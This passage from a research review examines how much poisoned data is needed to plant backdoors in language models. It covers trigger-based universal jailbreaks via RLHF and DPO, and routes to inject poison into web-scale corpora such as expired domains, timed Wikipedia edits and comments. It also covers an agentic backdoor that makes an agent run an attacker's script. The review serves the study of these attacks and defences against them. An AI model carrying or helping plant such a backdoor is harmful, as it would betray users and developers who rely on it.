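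Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing which pairs to poison. One method took the pairs whose gradients pointed most strongly in the dataset's average gradient direction. This worked better than random choice but worse than the simple score. When they used it to narrow down a set already chosen by score, it usually made small amounts of poison less effective. On Mistral with 1% of the data poisoned, the reward gap fell from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the poison evenly over different kinds of prompt did not help either.

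To use the score, the attacker needs the model, or a good substitute, and the clean dataset, and she must be able to alter whichever pairs rank highest. The 0.5% headline figure doesn't reflect these requirements. An ordinary annotator sees only her own tasks, and the developer may not yet have collected the rest of the data. Someone who publishes a finished preference dataset is in a much better position.

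An attacker who does not know which model the developer will train may gain little from using a substitute model to choose pairs. The pairs that scored highest for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 pairs. But the overlap that Pathmanathan and colleagues measured does not show how well pairs chosen for one model would poison another, because two different lists can both consist of unusually effective examples.

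The trigger matters more than the choice of pairs. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, they had to poison about 25% of the data to make Mistral generally more harmful, even when they chose which pairs to swap. Swapping random pairs took 50%.

### PPO and DPO with the same poison

Testing whether DPO itself is the weaker method requires holding the poison constant. In their preprint, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained models with both methods on data with 10% random poison and got similar results. They estimate that random poison takes effect at about 4% to 5% of the data for both methods, and they interpret this as a sign that RLHF methods in general resist random poison. This is close to Rando and Tramèr's conclusion, although the preprint is usually cited against it.

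Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods respond to deliberately chosen poison. Rando and Tramèr had gained little by poisoning the most harmful conversations. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the choice of examples matters less in PPO because it has two stages, first training a reward model and then reinforcement learning. The suspicion is reasonable but weakly supported. The accuracies that Rando and Tramèr report for different choices of poison describe the reward model, which random poison already corrupts at 0.5%, so a better choice could add little at that stage. None of these researchers used the DPO score to choose poison and then trained a chatbot on it with PPO.

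Under PPO, choosing which examples to poison can help an attacker whose goal is less ambitious than a universal jailbreak. RankPoison, an attack that Wang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, swaps the labels on selected pairs to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to generate. The attack leaves the model's refusals in place, so it is weak evidence of how much poisoned data a universal jailbreak needs.

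Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct comparison in *GREAT*. They wanted a backdoor that makes the model comply with violent requests when the tone is angry, rather than when one secret word appears. They generated more than 5,000 angry phrases with GPT-4.1, grouped them by similarity, and used the most central phrase of each group as a trigger. They reasoned that similar phrases push the model's parameters in similar directions, so a backdoor trained on a central phrase should also respond to the phrases close to it.

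When 1% of the pairs were poisoned using 100 such phrases, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests that came with an angry phrase it had not seen in training. With 100 phrases picked at random, the rate was 62.4%. With 10% of the pairs poisoned and 2,000 phrases, the rates were 85.6% and 63.4%, respectively. Angry people who write violent requests could easily set off such a backdoor without knowing it exists.

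The models did not refuse reliably to begin with, so the very high rates at a dose of 1% probably overstate the backdoor's effect. In one control, Dutta and colleagues planted a single rare word as the trigger and then tested the model on angry phrases instead. Nothing in that training would obviously make an angry phrase act as a trigger, yet the model gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the rare word itself. If the first figure roughly reflects how often the model complied anyway, the backdoor added only about 23 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues also report a rate of unintended harm, about 23% here, but they measured it on a mixed set of 200 prompts, of which only 50 were violent requests without a trigger. That rate therefore cannot show how often the model refused such requests.

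Dutta and colleagues then ran the same attack through PPO. These are the percentages of harmful answers from Gemma 2B with triggers used in its training.

| Trigger | DPO, 1% | PPO, 1% | DPO, 10% | PPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 67.5 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Many angry phrases | 68.0 | 60.0 | 75.5 | 68.5 |

DPO comes out as slightly more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons, by five to eight points. Nothing here resembles a tenfold difference.

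The 1% dose under PPO is compatible with Rando and Tramèr's 5% because the poison was much more concentrated. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts, of which the dataset holds 8,578, so 1% of all pairs is about 5% of the violent ones. They also tested the model only on violent requests, and they appear to have included the poison in SFT, which would train the model on harmful answers before PPO.

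### Other methods, other models, other triggers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods, and questioned the robustness of all four. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap, if only slightly. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one step.

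*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of method matters for Llama 2 7B. The attacks used a trigger to lower the quality of the model's answers in one respect, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and a public reward model scored the answers. In the table, a larger drop in score means a more successful attack.

| Method | Drop in helpfulness | Drop in harmlessness |
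|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 |

IPO resisted poisoning best, which Fu and colleagues think is partly because it overfits less. But it still lost two thirds as much harmlessness as DPO, and its normal behaviour, without the trigger, changed the most. rDPO gave little protection, even though it was designed to cope with wrong labels. It assumes that errors are equally likely on all pairs, whereas a backdoor attacker's wrong labels all fall on prompts that contain the trigger, where there are no correct labels to outweigh them.

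The comparison suggests that DPO's vulnerability is not specific to its loss function. It does not show whether PPO is safer, because all five methods learn directly from preference pairs.

Fu and colleagues also tested a narrow backdoor, using DPO to train 21 models to mention a chosen name, such as a company or a politician, whenever the prompt ended with an ordinary short question. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from under one percentage point for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5 14B. Model size did not predict the increase. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the largest, though not steadily. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7B to 12 points at 13B. Rando and Tramèr had found the same threshold for both of those Llama 2 sizes, so that finding may not carry over to other attacks, let alone to much larger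 models.

The trigger made an even bigger difference. When Fu and colleagues varied the trigger on Llama 3 8B, with the dose and target name fixed, the increase in mentions of the name ranged from 5 points with a smiley to 97 points with a rare command word. Phrases that fit poorly into ordinary text tended to work best. Rando and Tramèr had found that the choice of trigger hardly mattered, perhaps because all their triggers were odd strings. A poisoning rate therefore means little unless one also knows the trigger.

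The user does not always need the exact trigger either. Fu and colleagues marked clean prompts with the years 2022 and 2023 and poisoned ones with 2024 and 2025. The helpfulness score of Llama 3 8B fell from 63 to 27 for the poisoned years. It also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, which had never appeared in training. The model had apparently learned something like "after 2023". But rewording the short question removed most of the effect.

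Fu and colleagues varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of the chosen name, $f$, rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate, $r$:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their formula implies only a small effect at very low doses. If the logarithm is natural, the slopes they report mean that each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by between 1.8 and 6.2, while a dose of 0.1% raises it by at most a fifth, so a name that the model hardly ever mentions would remain rare. Some of the fitted lines also give frequencies above 100% before the dose reaches 5%, so they cannot hold over the whole range.

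### Preferring an answer is not the same as writing it

An attack can change which answer a model ranks higher and still have little effect on what it writes. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They studied poisoned datasets that raise a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. Most of their experiments used SFT, where the attack worked on 82% to 100% of triggered test inputs. In an appendix, they tried DPO with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about artificial intelligence, and the aim was to make the model express a negative view of it without being asked.

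Before DPO, Qwen2.5 7B gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs, and afterwards in 99.6%. Yet when Wu and colleagues had it answer new prompts about AI, it expressed the negative view only 7% of the time, up from 1%. Pythia 2.8B favoured the attacker's answer in 6.5% of the pairs before DPO and 98.7% afterwards, while the rate at which it expressed the negative view rose from 1% to 30%.

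Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that DPO optimises the relative probability of two answers rather than the probability of either. Suppose a model writes one particular refusal once in a thousand tries and one particular harmful answer once in a million. Training could make that refusal a billion-to-one event while leaving the harmful answer's probability unchanged. The harmful answer would then be a thousand times as likely as that refusal, but the model would write it no more often than before. The lost probability could go to refusals worded slightly differently. SFT is less prone to this because it raises the probability of the example answer.

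Some of the gap may also reflect memorisation, because Wu and colleagues measured the preference on pairs the model had trained on and the behaviour on new prompts. Measuring the preference on held-out pairs would show how much. The study also ran each configuration only once, and its target, a slightly negative tone, is subtler than compliance with a harmful request.

At low doses of poison, Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap between their reward model's rankings and what the chatbot wrote. Training without a reward model evidently does not remove this gap, so under either method an attacker has to change the model's behaviour as well as its learned preferences. Pathmanathan and colleagues scored text that their models had generated, so their results do show a change in behaviour.

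### Which results can be compared

The measures in the table below differ so much that most rows can be compared only with others from the same study. The two Llama 2 rows from Pathmanathan and colleagues differ only in the dose and the choice of poison, and the two rows from Dutta and colleagues differ only in the training method. Rando and Tramèr used the same data and kind of poison as Pathmanathan and colleagues, but Rando and Tramèr's measure of success sets no fixed level of harm. The rows from Fu and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues describe narrow backdoors and do not estimate the dose for a universal one.

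| Source | Method and model | Poisoning rate of the preference data | Choice of poison | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | 5% | Random | Harmlessness scores with and without the trigger separate |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | 4% | Random | GPT-4 harm rating of 3.43 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | By score from a clean copy | GPT-4 harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
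| Dutta and colleagues | DPO, Gemma 2B | 1% | Violent prompts, one rare word | Harmful answers to 67.5% of triggered violent requests |
| Dutta and colleagues | PPO, Gemma 2B | 1% | Violent prompts, one rare word | Harmful answers to 62.5% of triggered violent requests |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | 3% | Answers rewritten to include a name | Mentions of the name up by 67 points on average |
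| Wu and colleagues | DPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | Prompts about AI | Negative view of AI in 7% of answers |

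## The case that scraped pre-training data is the greater danger

To poison human feedback, an attacker must take part in the developer's data collection, or at least get access to a preference dataset before the developer downloads it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe". Developers scrape pre-training data from the web, where anyone can publish, and there is far too much of it for people to check. On this view, an attack is more likely to come from a stranger who publishes a website than from a dishonest annotator.

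The paper assumes, without testing, that post-training data is safe. The claim about pre-training data has had more scrutiny. It holds only if enough poison gets into the corpus and what the model learns from that poison survives the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Researchers who studied poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and examined the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could do this and found two ways.

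One way is to buy expired domains that large image datasets link to. Maintainers often cannot distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve any images to later users, but cannot change the captions. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way.

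| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
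| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had already expired. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset, returned an error message instead of poison, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with.

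They also tested whether so little control would matter. On a local copy of LAION-400M, they trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after replacing images that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give the attacker's label to six of ten chosen images. In a second test, a safety filter that relies on CLIP classified nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

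The other attack, on Wikipedia, is more relevant to the text that language models learn from. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in the data even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. The snapshots follow a regular schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when one would reach a given article. From this and the usual speed of reverts, they estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a maximum of 25.3%. They made no edits themselves and acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

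After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets added cryptographic fingerprints, which let users check that an image has not changed. Discarding the images that fail this check loses much of the data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most pre-training text comes, have no trusted original to compare with.

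### How much of a text corpus an outsider can reach

The main experiments on pre-training poison assume that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) defends this figure by combining the 6.5% estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Tampering with Wikipedia alone could therefore poison up to 0.27% of the data.

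The estimate depends heavily on the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent corpus from the same institute. The same 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of those documents. Developers may repeat Wikipedia articles in training, which would raise the figure, but it is far below 0.1%.

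Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid disturbing real websites, they worked on saved copies, replaced existing comments with poisoned text averaging 37.5 words, and put the pages through processing like that used for Dolma 3. The text-extraction tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

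$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than all of Wikipedia. But a comment is only a small part of a page, and the experiments measure poison in tokens. A corpus of 100 billion tokens, the size used in the experiments below, would need 100 million tokens of poison to reach 0.1%, or two million surviving comments at roughly 50 tokens each. To place that many, the attacker would have to try about 1.5 billion pages, of which about 50 million have comment sections. Many of those sections may also require a login or block automated posts, which Graf and colleagues could not see from saved pages.

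An attacker could publish much longer texts on her own websites, but these survival rates don't cover that case. She may also need far less than 0.1%, since experiments with simpler backdoors suggest that a small, fixed number of documents may be enough whatever the size of the corpus. For now, 0.1% is best treated as a generous estimate of how much an attacker could insert. Graf and colleagues have shown that outsiders can get some text into a corpus, but nobody has shown that they can get in that much.

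### The jailbreak that did not survive

Even with that allowance, the closest pre-training counterpart of a universal jailbreak backdoor failed. Zhang and colleagues, a team that included Rando and Tramèr, trained OLMo-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. For the jailbreak attack, 0.1% of those tokens came from dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request followed by a trigger and the assistant complies. They then applied clean SFT and DPO and tested the models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with the trigger attached. The responses, scored by a safety classifier, showed no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrites the backdoor.

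They tried three other attacks at the same poisoning rate, and all three left a measurable effect after SFT and DPO.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Denial of service | Write gibberish when the trigger is present | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
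| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, including private text, when the trigger is present | Leaks more than a clean model under a hand-written extraction prompt, except in the smallest model |
| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Consistent shift towards the planted preference |

Denial of service was the most robust of the four attacks. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1% and was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

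Too little poison does not explain why Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak failed. Rando and Tramèr planted their universal backdoor with about 2,100 preference pairs. Even at 500 tokens a pair, that is about a million tokens, a hundredth of what Zhang and colleagues used. The two studies differ in models and measures, but the gap is large, and it is evidence against the idea that pre-training is the easier place to plant this particular backdoor.

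It is less certain how far the failure applies to larger models. The trigger still had a strong effect on the poisoned models, which often produced incoherent text when it appeared. Some of that text hinted at unsafe content but contained nothing usable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. The models were trained on about 5% of the full OLMo corpus, and the 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original.

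It is also unclear how well the backdoor worked before safety training. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to measure most of the attacks on models that could not yet hold a conversation, and report only examples for that stage. In their jailbreak example, the model starts to go along with the request and then drifts into nonsense. Safety training may have removed a working backdoor, or the backdoor may have been weak from the start.

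The choice of safety data may have made the defence look stronger than it would with other data. The harmful requests in the poison and the safety examples for SFT and DPO all came from Anthropic's public preference data, so the clean training covered the same kinds of request as the poison, and perhaps some of the same requests. Zhang and colleagues also had to remove unsafe answers that annotators had marked as preferred, so post-training data is not always as safe as the argument for worrying about the web requires.

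### A command that did survive

The strongest evidence that pre-training poison can outlast post-training comes from an attack with a different goal. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies agents that operate a computer by writing commands. The attacker wants the agent to run one command, which downloads a script from her server and executes it.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text, with 0.1% poison. They then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. They compared two kinds of poison: documents that state a rule linking the trigger to the command, and dialogues in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other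 was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers.

The researchers tested about 1,000 prompts per trigger. They drew 32 samples from the model for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one sample contained the command. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts first, then the percentage of all samples that contained the command. Both were measured after GRPO and averaged over three training runs.

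| Poison | Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a rule | File path | 13.1 / 0.7 | 51.9 / 10.9 | 92.7 / 50.9 |
| States a rule | Rare string | 2.1 / 0.1 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 10.5 / 1.8 |
| Shows a dialogue | File path | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 0.1 |
| Shows a dialogue | Rare string | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The headline result of 92.7% therefore means about an even chance of success on any one attempt, and the 10.5% for the rare string means less than one in fifty. The researchers count a success in any of 32 samples because, they argue, a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

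This is a fair argument, but 32 attempts at the same prompt are not the same as 32 encounters with different users. If every sample had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, the success rate over 32 samples would be

$$1-(1-0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The observed rate was 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a few prompts. The model never produced the command on roughly nine prompts in ten, and produced it about once in six samples on the rest. An attacker whose trigger reached users with varied requests would have an even chance of at least one success after about 38 encounters.

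The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the test prompts. For the file path, the researchers used requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, they used everyday tasks such as listing files and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Their control tests, in which the poisoned models almost never produced the command, also used everyday tasks. The results therefore do not show how often the 4B model would run the attacker's script when a setup request contained some other company's path. Clean models never produced the command on any prompt, so the poison is certainly the cause, but it is less certain that the path alone is the trigger.

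The effect was also far weaker at lower rates of poison. The researchers tested these rates mainly on the 4B model with the rare string and documents that state a rule, and did only one training run for each rate.

| Poisoning rate of the pre-training corpus | Any of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 14 of 1,000 prompts, in about 22 of 32,000 samples. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. But the result at 0.0005% is higher than the result with twenty times as much poison, which the researchers attribute to noise between runs. Runs varied considerably at a rate of 0.1%, where three runs of the 4B model that differed only in their random seed ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. The 20.0% in the table above is the highest of the three.

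The file path trigger worked very well at 0.1% but has barely been tested at lower doses. The 1.7B model with 2,500 poisoned documents never produced the command after GRPO, and neither did the 4B model with 250. The claim that the attack remains possible at 0.0005% therefore applies to the weaker trigger, which succeeded in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

### Why compliance is harder to plant than a command

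A fixed command and a universal jailbreak ask very different things of a model. Let $x$ be a request, $t$ the trigger and $c$ the attacker's command. To plant the command, the attacker needs

$$\pi(c \mid x+t) \ \text{to be high for every } x$$

The output is the same each time, so the model only has to memorise one string and when to use it. For a jailbreak, let $h_x$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$. The attacker then needs

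$$\pi(h_x \mid x+t) \ \text{to be high while} \ \pi(h_x \mid x) \ \text{stays low}$$

A universal jailbreak needs a different answer for every request, and the model has to be able to write it. The attacks of Zhang and colleagues fit this distinction well. Producing gibberish takes no skill, repeating a prompt takes only copying, and a planted preference concerns one pair of names. The jailbreak attack failed, and it was the only one that required the model to compose a new and competent answer.

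Later training also affects the two goals differently. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with refusals, so it directly counters $h_x$ on prompts that differ from triggered prompts by a single word. It has no examples that counter a command the developer doesn't know about. In the 4B model with the file path, the success rate over 32 samples was 92.0% before DPO on safety data and 91.3% after.

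Timing may matter too. A reward model learns the trigger as a switch because its data also contains refusals without the trigger. A model in pre-training has not yet learned to refuse, so a trigger has little to switch off. Safety training later teaches the model to refuse, but that data is clean, so nothing in it marks the trigger as an exception. This explanation is consistent with the failed jailbreak, but nobody has tested it.

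However, a planted behaviour may not survive post-training even when the post-training data doesn't directly oppose it. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, the 1.3B model favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After SFT on clean chat and safety data, the difference fell to 2.6 points, though that data probably contained little about Citroën or Renault. Similarly, dialogues showing the attacker's command left almost no trace after clean post-training, even though the safety data did not oppose them. The experimenters suspect that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response, whereas a stated rule survives as a learned fact about the world.

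If they are right, the failed jailbreak is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues used only dialogues. The 2024 study used the weaker kind of poison to try to produce general compliance, and the 2026 study used the stronger kind but tried only a fixed command. Neither tested whether the stronger kind can produce general compliance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists as an open question whether behaviour that a model cannot reduce to a memorised string would persist equally well.

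The evidence on model size is mixed too. The command became more likely with every increase in size up to 4B parameters, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse. After SFT, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while their two largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so it is a guess whether either trend would continue in a frontier model.

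A narrow backdoor can still do harm. An agent that runs an attacker's script harms its own user, even if the user has done nothing unusual. The command is fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script on her server at any time, even long after the developer has finished training.

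## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples decides

Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of a dataset of 42,537 preference pairs, or about 2,127 pairs. The two figures are equivalent for that dataset, but not for a developer with a million pairs. If the share decides whether the attack works, the attacker needs 50,000 poisoned pairs, and the developer can make the attack harder by collecting more data. If the number decides, 2,127 pairs are still enough, though they make up only 0.2% of the total, and a larger dataset gives no protection.

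### 250 documents at every scale

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, decides whether poisoning works comes from pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), whose institutions include Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

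The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish, as in the denial-of-service attack of Zhang and colleagues. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The last column of the table shows how many documents each model would have needed if success had required the share that worked on the smallest model.

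| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Model size and data grew together in this comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the result. But these runs varied the amount of clean data only fourfold at each model size.

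They found the same pattern when they resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, with a trigger that switched its language from English to German. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on by that point. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch (the group of examples used for a single update of the model). The researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of updates that include poisoned examples. If so, the number of poisoned examples is only a good proxy for the number of such updates.

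A summary by Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. That limit matters here because Zhang and colleagues planted the gibberish backdoor with a million tokens of poison but failed to plant a jailbreak with a hundred million. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Their result with 250 documents is evidence about how the requirement changes with scale, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many documents a universal jailbreak would take.

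### Fine-tuning a model to comply

In a second set of experiments in the same study, closer to the jailbreak, Souly and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The training data combined ordinary harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. Total dataset size ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

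Again the number of poisoned examples decided, and a hundredfold increase in the data made little difference. The researchers fitted a formula to the attack success rate of the Llama model, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The trend is more reliable than the exact counts, because a similar formula for a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 predicts a success rate of 80% with fewer than 40 examples, while the experiments needed between 50 and 90.

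The count also depends on how the developer trains. A high learning rate (the size of each update) lowered the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 needed for the language switch to 20, and a low one raised it to 90. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more of it after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. So the number is nearly constant only if the training settings stay the same and the poison is spread evenly through the data.

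A larger gap in the evidence is that Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and varied only the number of harmless instructions. This matters because refusals most directly oppose a backdoor that concerns harmful requests, and a helpful answer to a question about cooking does little to oppose it. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr's data at a 5% poisoning rate had nineteen honest pairs about harmlessness for each poisoned one.

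The results of Sanderson and colleagues make this gap less worrying for SFT. Their 90 poisoned examples worked in a dataset with 4,500 refusals, roughly 50 for every poisoned example. But they did not vary the number of refusals while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so with fewer refusals the attack might have needed fewer poisoned examples, or more.

The nearest comparison for the reward model is a classifier, since both learn from labels. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough whether the training set held roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

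### What a second pass of PPO can show

Rando and Tramèr got a weak universal backdoor from two passes of PPO at a 3% poisoning rate, which they take as a sign that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. This is the main evidence for that view. The table shows what the chatbot was trained on in each run.

| PPO run | Triggered prompts seen | Clean prompts seen | Universal backdoor |
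|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, one pass | 1,276 | 41,261 | No |
| 4%, one pass | 1,701 | 40,836 | No |
| 3%, two passes | 2,552 | 82,522 | Yes, but weak |
| 5%, one pass | 2,127 | 40,410 | Yes |

A second pass trains the model on the same clean and poisoned prompts again, so the poisoned share stays at 3% and the number of different poisoned prompts is unchanged. Yet the attack failed after one pass and succeeded after two, so the amount of training on the poison evidently matters as well as the share.

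Only the comparison of two passes at 3% with one pass at 5% seems to favour the share over the number, because the chatbot saw more triggered prompts at 3% and still learned a weaker backdoor. This could be because the reward model was less thoroughly reversed at 3%. Repetition could also explain it, if a prompt teaches the chatbot less the second time. Or the 42,000 additional clean prompts may have strengthened the chatbot's habit of refusing. Only this last explanation would mean that clean data protects the model, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

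The paper's other results don't separate the effect of the share from that of the number either. One run at 3% used a larger dataset because it added the helpfulness data, but the attack had already failed at 3% without that data. The remaining runs all used a preference dataset of the same size, in which each percentage point was 425 pairs, so any threshold in the share is also a threshold in the number.

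### Turning rates into counts

The same problem affects most published thresholds for preference data. The rows below all come from the harmlessness pairs that Rando and Tramèr used. The last two columns show what each result would mean for a developer with a million pairs.

| Result | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | Share of a million, if the number decides | Pairs needed in a million, if the share decides |
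|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model corrupted (Rando and Tramèr) | 0.5% | 212 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| DPO, chosen pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 1% | 425 | 0.04% | 10,000 |
| DPO, random pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 4% | 1,700 | 0.17% | 40,000 |
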